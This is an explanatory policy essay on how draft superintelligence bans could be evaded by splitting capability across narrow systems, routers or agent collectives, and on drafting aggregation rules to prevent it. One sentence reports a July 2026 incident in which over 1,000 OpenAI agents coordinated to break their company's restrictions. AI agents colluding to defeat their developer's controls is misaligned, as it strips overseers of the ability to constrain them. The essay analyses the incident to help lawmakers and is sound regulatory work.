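# How a legal ban on superintelligence can be avoided by splitting the system, and how to draft against it

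## Why it matters what a superintelligence ban counts as one system

A superintelligence ban is a law that forbids people and companies from developing or using artificial intelligence that exceeds human cognitive performance across most or all domains. Members of the UK Parliament and the US Congress introduced such bills in September 2026. Most such proposals prohibit "an AI system" with certain capabilities, so anyone who drafts or applies one has to know what counts as one system.

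Suppose a law bans any AI system that outperforms humans in most domains, and the regulator tests twenty domains, so "most" means eleven or more. A company runs four systems, each of which outperforms humans in a different five domains and does poorly in the rest. A small program sends each request to whichever system is best at that kind of work, so customers see one service that outperforms humans in all twenty domains. If the law says only "an AI system", it could mean each of the four systems, in which case the company has complied, or the whole service, in which case the company has built what the legislature meant to forbid.

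### Models, systems and computing power

Today's AI products are built around a *model*, a trained network that produces its outputs through a long chain of arithmetic. The results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In *training*, developers run the model on large amounts of data while a procedure adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. They usually leave the weights unchanged once the product is in use. Running the finished model on a new request is called *inference*. Both stages use computing power, which AI law usually measures in floating-point operations, or *FLOP*. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second.

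*Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "inference-time scaling" for improving a system's capabilities by giving it more inference compute. A simple way to do this is to run the model repeatedly on the same problem. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in twenty tries, and a checking program can recognise a right answer. Fifty independent tries then produce at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. The developer gets this improvement without changing the weights or spending any more FLOP on training.

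The checking program and the loop that calls the model fifty times form a *scaffold*, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan of work. Benchmark operators call it a harness. A model is an *agent* if its scaffold lets it choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal.

An *AI system* is one or more models together with the software, tools and data that make them usable. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screening 896 academic papers. They define a model as the trained parameters and their architecture. A system adds an interface with the outside world and the configuration that connects everything, and they count agents as systems. Under these definitions, an adapter, which is a small set of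 extra trained weights attached to a finished model, is part of the model. The standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation are not, and neither is a database that the product searches for facts.

Sun and colleagues also propose a test by which several trained parts count as a single model if they work together to produce one inference and cannot produce it on their own. A mixture-of-experts network, in which a routing mechanism sends each piece of the input to a few of many sub-networks, is one model by this test. The four systems in the example contain at least four models, since each can answer requests by itself. The two arrangements look much alike on a diagram, and a developer has some freedom to choose between them.

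The same definitions count against the company at the level of the system. Together, the four systems, the program that sorts requests and the customer's screen include several models, an interface and a configuration, so they form a system, and Sun and colleagues accept that one system may contain others. A court that reasoned this way would find a forbidden system in the example. It would find this harder to conclude if the customer ran the sorting program, or if four companies each sold one of the four systems, because nobody would then supply the whole.

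### The parts of a threshold rule

Laws that single out powerful AI usually use a threshold rule, which has five parts: a unit, a measure, a level, a moment of measurement and a responsible person. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the model's provider then has extra duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

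| Part of the rule | EU AI Act | The imagined ban |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A general-purpose AI model | An AI system |
| Measure | Computing power spent on training | Domains in which it outperforms humans |
| Level | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than ten of twenty |
| Moment | Training | A test before release |
| Responsible person | The provider | The developer |

Let m(x) be the measured value of a unit x, and L the level. The rule applies if m(x) > L for at least one unit. *Decomposition* means arranging units x₁ to xₙ so that m(xᵢ) ≤ L for each, while the value for all of them working together is above L. In the example, L is ten, each system scores five and the service scores twenty. A developer can do this by exploiting any part of the rule except L.

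If the law measures each agent separately, a developer can avoid the ban by building an *agent collective*, many agents whose combined work exceeds the banned level although no single agent does. Companies already argue about what counts as one system when regulators challenge them. Clearview AI, a US company, built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. According to Sun and colleagues, when regulators objected that the system violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that its algorithm and its database were separate technical components and that the algorithm by itself was neutral. The company kept operating in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The case is good evidence that companies will make this argument, but Sun and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to differences in privacy law, so it is weak evidence that the argument works.

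If the law counts the domains a system covers, a developer can use *narrow components*, spreading the domains over several specialised systems so that each stays under the count. A law that measures training compute leaves a different gap, as does one that tests a model only before release. The model can pass the test and exceed the level later, when somebody runs it with a better scaffold and more computing power, so that the *capability appears only at inference*. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing compute thresholds it reviews all count training and that none attaches obligations to inference. A treaty draft of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also sets its thresholds in training compute.

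If a ban restricts what "a developer" may build, developers can divide the work among separate legal entities, each of which trains, assembles or operates one part and can truthfully deny having built the whole. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative staff, that companion terms such as "developer" often matter as much as the definition of AI itself. They add that general-purpose models make the problem worse, because a larger and more varied group of actors influences how such a system performs.

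Changing the level changes how many pieces a developer must split a system into, but it doesn't create new ways to split it. Training four models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, yet each model stays under the EU figure. If the legislature lowered the figure to 10^24, the developer would need sixteen models. That is a real obstacle, since sixteen small models may be much less useful than four larger ones. Whether the abilities of several models add up at all is an empirical question that can't be answered by adding up their FLOP. But a legislature that relies on the level alone has to keep lowering it, which brings more and more harmless products under the law. Levels also become outdated as training compute grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of leading systems, and the largest training runs probably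 passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Leaving it unclear what counts as one system is a bigger problem than it may seem, for two practical reasons. First, companies report their own compute figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them, or of checking whether a developer had spread its training across reporting boundaries. The company that reports a figure therefore also decides, initially, what it counts as one model. Second, the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A statute can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, so Adams and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that legislators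 can no longer leave definitions to agencies. But if the statute merely leaves "system" vague, a judge will decide what it means, possibly years after the company has made its design choices.

### Deliberate avoidance and ordinary engineering

Companies had reasons to build products from parts long before anyone proposed a ban. Sun and colleagues observe that what a provider sells as a "model" is often a bundle of the bare model with safety filters, content moderation and standing instructions. The companies' own documents reflect the change. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Agents often consist of layers from several firms. Regulators even ask for some of these parts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists input and output filters among the appropriate safety measures,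 and such a filter may itself be a trained model. So a regulator can infer very little about anyone's motives from the presence of several models in one product.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) examine deliberate splitting under the EU AI Act. They use the legal term "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They catalogue only practices that comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent and make economic sense for the firm. They acknowledge that, in mid-2025, there was little documentation of firms avoiding the EU AI Act this way, and they rely largely on precedents from other fields.

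For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. But plant breeders had been irradiating seeds for decades before the EU had any such rule, so some firms may have been continuing an old practice while others were avoiding the law.

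The three conditions have the same difficulty, since all of them can hold when nobody intends to avoid the ban. The company with four systems may have chosen specialised models because they are cheaper to run, but it still complies with the letter of the ban, defeats its purpose and saves money. To identify deliberate avoidance, one also has to ask whether the company would have divided the product this way without the ban. A costly redesign just after the law passed, with no technical benefit, would suggest that it would not have.

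Yew and colleagues also explain why firms would be tempted to look for loopholes. They cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act can add up to 17 per cent to development costs, while fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. Firms therefore have reason to avoid the requirements without breaking the letter of the law. The temptation should be stronger under a ban, because a company cannot make a banned product legal by spending more on compliance.

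Motive matters a great deal in deciding who deserves punishment, but much less in judging the danger, since a service that outperforms humans in twenty domains can do the same things whatever its makers intended. A clause that applies only to splits meant to evade the ban will therefore miss a company that split its system to save money, while a clause that ignores motive and counts the parts together will cover it. Counting this way need not burden ordinary multi-part products as long as the threshold stays high. A shopping assistant made of six models, for example, remains far below "most domains" however their capabilities are added up. The hard cases are products whose makers had good engineering reasons for every division but whose combined capability is still above the threshold.

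### From a public statement to two bills

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By the end of the month the institute had counted almost 65,000 signatures.

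In the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government what plans it had for an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that warns of extinction risk from superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). ControlAI then wrote a bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill on 8 September 2026 without government backing, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill on 23 September. Their ban would be permanent, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, whereas the 2025 statement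 named conditions for lifting a ban.

The move from a statement to draft legislation also changed the wording from "artificial intelligence" to "system". The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as "artificial intelligence capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". "Artificial intelligence" is a mass noun there, like "water", and signatories of a statement of principle can leave open how much of it counts as one superintelligence. People drafting a criminal offence have to name a thing that someone can be guilty of building. The sponsors' summary of the US bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, refers to "an artificial intelligence system", and the long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* refers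 to "artificial superintelligence systems".

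## What the published drafts count as one system

Four published texts show what drafters have counted as one system so far: the UK and US bans of September 2026, a draft treaty, and an earlier US bill that would make developers submit powerful systems for testing. Each describes a single thing, usually "a system". The UK draft, the treaty draft and the testing bill contain no rule for adding several AI systems together, and neither the sponsors' summaries nor the press reports of the US ban mention one. Some of the wording is still broad enough to cover a service that one company has assembled from many models, but it is much less likely to cover a product that customers assemble themselves or that several companies build in parts.

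### The four texts and their status

ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill has 42 clauses and a few errors. For example, clause 20 sets the penalty for an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9). A parliamentary version would probably correct these errors, so the version Alex Sobel presented in September may differ from the May draft, and anyone citing a clause should check it there first. Other countries may copy the definitions, since the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

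Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, before the full text was public, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill still had no number when they unveiled it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* later described it as still in committee. The Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

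The treaty draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It is a proposal for governments to adopt and is not legally binding.

The testing bill is S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They could not deploy a system until they complied, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The testing programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, though the bill doesn't ban it.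 Somebody drafting a ban could easily copy the bill's definition of an AI system. Both US bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

### What counts as an AI system

S. 2938 has the narrowest wording. It defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool within the field of artificial intelligence". The company in the earlier example has four systems that each outperform humans in five of twenty domains, and a small program that sorts requests among them. Each trained network is clearly "a particular model". The whole service might be "a particular program", but the bill has no rule for choosing between the two descriptions, and the company will prefer to count each network as a separate system. Testers could ask for the weights, the code and "the interface engine or other implementation", so they would see more than the bare network,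 but only for a system that somebody had already picked out.

Clause 2 of the UK draft is far broader. It defines an AI system as one "capable of adapting its behaviour" in response to inputs or to changes around it, "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". It doesn't mention software or computers, and it gives no test for where one system ends and another begins. Read literally, it covers the four systems and the sorting program together, because the whole assembly responds to requests and its developers have not fixed every response in advance. The sorting program would probably not be an AI system by itself if it follows fixed rules, but that doesn't help the company, because the program is part of a larger whole that does adapt.

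Other clauses of the draft support this reading. Clause 6 refers to "AI systems or their components". Clause 25 lets inspectors demand access to an AI system "including its interfaces, tools and technical functionality", and clause 17 lists trained models among the items used or produced in developing a superintelligent system. An AI system in this draft can evidently contain models and tools.

The company could correctly reply that each of its four systems also fits clause 2 and is harmless, but this is no defence to a ban. A threshold rule applies as soon as one unit exceeds the threshold, so a prosecutor needs only one correct description of the facts in which a unit does so. The service may be one system and also contain four smaller ones, just as a car and its engine are both machines. The same argument is available under S. 2938 if a judge accepts that the service is "a particular program".

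MIRI's treaty draft defines AI as "a computational system" that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action in the world. This definition is also broad enough to cover a network of many models on many computers. The draft then applies its definition of superintelligence to "any AI". That phrase covers every kind of AI, but it has the same limit as "an AI system" because the superintelligence definition applies to each AI separately.

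All these definitions become less useful as the parts become less closely connected. In ordinary English, a system is a set of parts that work together, and none of the texts specifies how closely they must work together. A judge could look for common ownership, a shared memory, a common goal or a constant exchange of data, and these tests would give different answers for some products. If a customer buys the four systems from four companies and copies answers between them by hand, a judge might not count them as one system.

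In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a sponsor of the US ban, cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Nobody had designed the agents to act as a group. Yet the summaries and reports of the bill mostly define superintelligence as something one system has or is, so it's unclear whether such a group would count.

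### What makes a system superintelligent

The US definition changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The 3 September summary by Sanders and Casar covered a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their 23 September release, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's text covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

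These are paraphrases, and the exact words are in the bill. But the differences between them affect how easily a company could avoid the ban by splitting its system. Five domains out of twenty might well count as "a broad range", in which case each of the four systems in the example is illegal by itself and the company gains nothing from the split. But five is not "most" of twenty, so all four are legal under the later wording.

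The words "or tasks" could partly undo this change. Suppose the twenty domains contain 100 tasks, 60 of them in the five domains that one system has mastered. That system outperforms humans in most tasks, although it covers only a quarter of the domains. A company could respond by dividing its systems differently, and a regulator would then have to defend its list of tasks as well as its list of domains.

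The US bill's alternative definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call reports a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. A component with one of these characteristics could be illegal even if the finished product were not.

Clause 3 of the UK draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can defeat, get around or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police as they do their work. The definition doesn't compare AI with humans. It also sets no threshold number of domains, so a company can't avoid it by keeping each system below one. The company would instead have to separate the abilities that are dangerous in combination. For example,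 one system might find weaknesses in government networks while another manipulates officials and a third raises money. Clause 3 requires the damage to follow from "its capabilities", meaning those of the AI system, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the three form one system.

The treaty draft sets a much higher bar, requiring that the AI be able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that could overpower the British government but not kill everybody would meet the UK definition but not this one. The definition matters less in MIRI's draft because the draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. S. 2938 also defines superintelligence, though none of the bill's prohibitions depend on the definition. Quiver Quantitative paraphrases it as an AI that can surpass human cognitive capabilities and potentially operate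 beyond human oversight.

The choice between model and system also affects the US bill's temporary pause on less powerful AI. According to Stan, the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU AI Act uses the same figure but applies it to each model separately, so the four models in the earlier training example each fall below it. If a service containing all four is one system under the US bill, their combined 1.6 × 10^25 operations might make it subject to the pause, depending on whether the bill's exact wording lets a regulator add the figures together. A drafter who wants this result should state that the training of every model in a system counts toward the total.

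### Changes made after a system is built

The UK draft partly covers capabilities that appear only after training, because it creates separate offences of developing, deploying and operating a superintelligent system. Somebody who runs such a system can therefore commit an offence even if its models were legal when the developer released them.

But these offences require different states of mind, and the draft doesn't define any of the three verbs. A developer is guilty if it acts intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk, while deployment and operation are offences only if they are intentional. Suppose a company connects four existing systems without aiming to create a superintelligence, and ignores clear warnings that the result might be one. Recklessness is enough to convict the company if connecting the systems counts as developing a new one, but may not be if it counts only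 as operating existing ones. The drafters could close this gap by stating that developing a system includes assembling it from existing ones.

According to Tom's Guide, the US bill prohibits developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing a forbidden system. The list doesn't include operating one, though a customer who assembles such a system might count as its developer. The sponsors' first summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold. Their 23 September press release doesn't mention modification, possibly only because the release is short.

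The treaty draft counts further training of a finished model towards its limits, but its definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change the weights, such as prompting. S. 2938 treats anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, but doesn't define "substantially". It also defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. A company that connected a thousand agents and used them only in its own offices would therefore not be deploying them, though it would still have to take part in the testing programme.

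### Provisions that look beyond one system

The UK draft addresses the risk that capabilities combine. Clause 35 requires the government to report to Parliament every year on international risks, including "the emergence, aggregation or coalescence of capabilities". These capabilities are the dangerous abilities that the draft treats as warning signs, such as attacking computer networks. The report must also cover "cross-border enforcement and evasion risks".

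However, the government can do little about a combination after reporting it. Clause 29 allows the Home Secretary to give emergency directions, for example to stop using certain equipment, but only when one of the dangerous abilities "in an AI system" has reached or is approaching a risky level. If several systems have that ability only in combination, the Home Secretary would first have to argue that they are one AI system. The draft has no aggregation clause to settle the argument, and no general anti-evasion provision.

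A prosecutor could cite clause 35 to argue that Parliament knew capabilities could combine and must have meant "system" broadly. The company would answer that Parliament mentioned aggregation in the reporting duty but left it out of the offence, and that judges usually treat such a difference as deliberate. The company's argument seems somewhat stronger, especially in a criminal case. Neither argument is decisive, because the aggregation of capabilities could also mean one system acquiring several capabilities.

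Clause 5 addresses one kind of split, between an AI system and a person. A developer might claim that its system can't do something dangerous because a person has to carry out part of the work. Under the clause, a system still has a dangerous ability "independently" if the person's role is nominal, or if the person merely provides resources or follows the system's directions. The clause doesn't mention help from another AI system. One could infer that such help never prevents an ability from being independent, but the rule applies only to the warning-sign abilities, not to the definition of superintelligence in clause 3. A drafter could extend it to clause 3 and mention other AI systems as well as people.

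The other texts also address combinations, but they don't count several AI systems as one. MIRI's treaty draft adds up the computing power of connected chips but has no similar rule for the systems that run on them. S. 2938 asks the Department of Energy to propose ways of monitoring hardware and cloud computing, based on how they relate to "emergent capabilities", and leaves any binding rule to a later law. The sponsors of the US ban want to penalize attempts to "circumvent" it, but that wording seems to cover only deliberate splits.

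### Whether the singular includes the plural

A drafter might reply that none of this matters, because statutes already treat the singular as including the plural. In the United States, the Dictionary Act (1 U.S.C. § 1) provides that singular words "include and apply to several persons, parties, or things" unless the context indicates otherwise. Section 6 of the UK's Interpretation Act 1978 has the same effect unless the contrary intention appears.

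The rule covers several systems that each meet the definition, but it doesn't normally cover several that meet it only jointly. Suppose a law forbids people to keep a dog that weighs more than 50 kilograms. Somebody with two 60-kilogram dogs breaks the law, even though it mentions only "a dog". Somebody with two 30-kilogram dogs doesn't, because the limit applies to each dog and not to their total weight. The four systems in the example are like the two lighter dogs, since each is under the limit.

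The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021). Under immigration law, certain consequences follow when the government serves a person with "a notice to appear" that contains specified information. The government had spread the information over two documents and argued that together they were enough. The Court held 6–3 that the law required a single document containing all of it. It read the Dictionary Act as allowing the phrase to apply to many notices, but not allowing several incomplete documents to make up one notice.

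The plural may help a prosecutor more when a law defines things by what they can do. "Students who passed most of their exams" refers to each student separately, but "students who surrounded the building" refers to the group, because no student can surround a building alone. Read in the plural, clause 3 of the UK draft would cover AI systems which can cause serious damage because of *their* capabilities, and a prosecutor could reasonably argue that this describes a group. The sponsors' first summary of the US ban used the plural in its alternative definition, which covered "AI systems that have sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity. In press reports of the final bill, Stan, Roll Call and the Los Angeles Times use the singular, while Tom's Guide uses the plural.

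That argument would still be a risky basis for a prosecution. The UK draft allows sentences of up to life imprisonment and the US bill up to 20 years, and courts in both countries traditionally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Reading the singular to include the plural is even less likely to work under S. 2938, because "a particular model, program, or tool" suggests one identifiable item. Neither interpretation act governs a treaty. International law requires a treaty's words to be read in context and in light of its purpose, which leaves more room for a group of systems to count, but the same problem would arise in the national laws needed to put the treaty into effect.

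A regulator does better to argue that the assembled service is one system, because the singular word "system" then covers it. *Niz-Chavez* is less of an obstacle to this argument, since people expect a system, unlike a notice, to have parts. But the regulator still has to prove that the parts are connected closely enough to count as one system, and none of the four texts provides a test for that.

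| | UK draft (May 2026) | US ban, as summarised and reported | MIRI treaty draft | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | An AI system that adapts in ways its developers did not fully specify | A system | "Any AI", meaning a computational system | "A particular model, program, or tool" |
| Superintelligence | Can seriously damage UK security by defeating the authorities | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Can surpass human cognition and may operate beyond oversight; no ban |
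| Later changes | Separate offences of deploying and operating | "Can easily be modified" in the first summary; absent from the later release | Further training counts; frontier methods exclude prompting | Anyone who "substantially modifies" a system is a developer |
| Adds AI systems together? | No; aggregation appears only in a reporting duty | No such rule mentioned | No, although it adds up connected chips | No |
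| Status in late 2026 | Bill presented on 8 September without government backing | In committee | Proposal by a non-profit | In a Senate committee; no later action listed |

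## When capability is spread over narrow components or many agents

Suppose the company in the earlier example divides its twenty domains among five systems instead of four, with four domains in each. One system covers law, accounting, tax and insurance, another covers chemistry, biology, medicine and pharmacology, and the other three cover the remaining twelve. The small program that sorts requests among them is called a *router*. As before, each system is legal if the law measures it separately, although the service covers all twenty domains.

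The company could have stayed under the limit with only two systems of ten domains each, and its five-system version would stay legal even if the legislature lowered the limit from eleven domains to five.

The router reduces the service's accuracy only slightly. If it picks the right system 97 per cent of the time, and that system answers 90 per cent of requests correctly, the service answers at least 87 per cent correctly. The router doesn't need to outperform humans at anything, since telling a tax question from a chemistry question is easy.

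Routing makes a service broader, but in each domain the service is still no better than the best single system for it. A request to design a drug, patent it and raise money for a trial belongs to several domains at once, so somebody has to divide the job, pass results between systems and combine them. The customer could do this, or the company could add a model to do it, called an *orchestrator*.

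How well orchestration works therefore matters more for some definitions than for others. A router alone is enough to evade a definition that counts domains, like the reported wording of the US ban. Clause 3 of the UK draft instead concerns threats to national security. Several systems could jointly pose such a threat only by combining their skills in one long operation, which requires effective orchestration.

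### Why drafters count domains anyway

Drafters have good reason to require breadth. A law against any system that outperforms humans at something would ban calculators and chess programs, which have beaten the best human players for decades. Requiring a system to outperform humans in a minimum number of domains keeps such tools legal, but developers can also use that number to work out exactly how narrow each component has to be.

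An express exemption for narrow AI makes the ban easier to avoid. Suppose the legislature exempts "any system designed for a specific field" to reassure hospitals and drug companies. The company gives each of its five systems a field, such as "business services" or "life sciences". Even if a court found that the whole service was one system, the company could argue that the legislature had expressly permitted every part, and that connecting five lawful products must be lawful too. It wouldn't have this argument under a plain count of domains. An exemption that depends on what a system was "designed for" is also weak because most of the evidence about design comes from the company's own documents. A drafter who wants such an exemption could limit it to a narrow system used by itself, and use an aggregation clause to cover services that contain one.

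Instead of training narrow systems, the company could make five copies of one general model that outperforms humans in all twenty domains, and add filters so that each copy refuses requests outside its four domains. This works only if the law measures what each product does as sold. All five copies would be illegal under a law that covers what the model could do without the filters.

### General capability from limited parts

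Well before anyone drafted a ban, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that general capability could come from many limited systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticised the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single mind that pursues goals, and suggested looking at how people produce AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what they make possible. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. According to Lee's (2021) summary in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, a service delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. It may be superintelligent at that task and useless at everything else. If there are services for every task, including developing new services, the collection has general capability although no single service does.

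Drexler's forecast closely resembles the example of the company with five systems, but he thought of it partly as a safer way to develop AI. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he argued that increasingly automated AI research could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent, and that doing without agents that make long-term plans might avoid some dangers. So it isn't obvious that a ban should cover the AI services he described. A legislature might permit them if it mainly fears a system with goals of its own, but would not if it also fears what a government or a criminal could do with superhuman abilities in every field. The review also mentions that specialised tools might behave like an agent when combined, even if none of them is one, which weakens the case for permitting them.

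The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named the more general idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence*, the book defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Such a collective does best at tasks that divide into parts its members can complete in parallel, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. Its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Bostrom distinguished this from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. It is much less clear that adding members would enable a collective to do such work.

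Bostrom set his threshold for superintelligence high enough to exclude existing organisations. AISafety.info, an educational website, points out that corporations are collective intelligences but fall short of his definition. A law that measures agents as a group should also state whether it compares them with one person or with an organisation. Ten thousand agents may outperform one accountant without outperforming an accounting firm, so a law that doesn't specify the comparison may ban a large but unremarkable automated office.

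In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply the idea to current AI agents. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do any task that humans can routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, an orchestrator produces a financial report by asking one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to write and run code that analyses the trends, and then combining the results. None of the agents could have written the report alone. AGI is a lower standard than superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies to a ban on either.

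Their main argument for expecting such a patchwork is economic. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, which increases demand for routers and orchestrators. Scaffolds add to the specialisation, because a scaffold that improves an agent at one kind of work often makes it worse at others. Shared technical standards then let agents from different developers find each other and exchange work, so the patchwork could form without anyone trying to avoid a law.

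Tomašev and colleagues expect that people may not recognise a patchwork AGI when it appears. It could develop gradually as agents acquire skills, or suddenly when somebody adds a better orchestrator to an existing network. It might have no central orchestrator if agents can buy or borrow each other's skills directly. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a group that includes people as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow jobs. Clause 5 of the UK draft similarly disregards a person who merely follows a system's directions.

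They propose looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no single member can solve, in enough different domains to meet a standard of general intelligence. This test is sensible for orchestrated teams, but applied strictly it would miss the company with the router, because every request there goes to one system that can answer it alone. A law that used only this test would leave the simplest kind of splitting legal, so the drafter also needs to count the domains that the service covers.

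Both tests require somebody to examine the group. Checking each agent separately is not enough. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork hypothesis, identifies a gap between verifying each agent's safety and assuring the safety of the whole.

### What teams of agents gain and lose

Whether several AI agents outperform one depends mostly on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also talk to each other.

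These choices produced 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total budget of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The members of a team therefore had to split the token budget that a single agent could use alone. For each benchmark, the table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent, averaged over the models.

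| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team, relative change | Worst kind of team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

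The average over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent, which is nearly useless for predicting the result on any particular task. Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, without waiting for one another. They did badly at Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. The teams unnecessarily assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, and used up their budget on messages.

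Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of tasks. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents is roughly proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of 45 per cent. This threshold is imprecise because the margin of error around 0.040 includes zero, and the 0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related. Still, the rule fit 94 per cent of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked, so it's a reasonable rule of thumb.

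A company that splits a system to avoid a ban only needs the team to keep most of the single system's performance. Kim and colleagues asked whether a team is better than one agent, so their 45 per cent figure doesn't show that splitting stops working at that point. In their overall averages, centralised teams succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, against 46.6 per cent for single agents.

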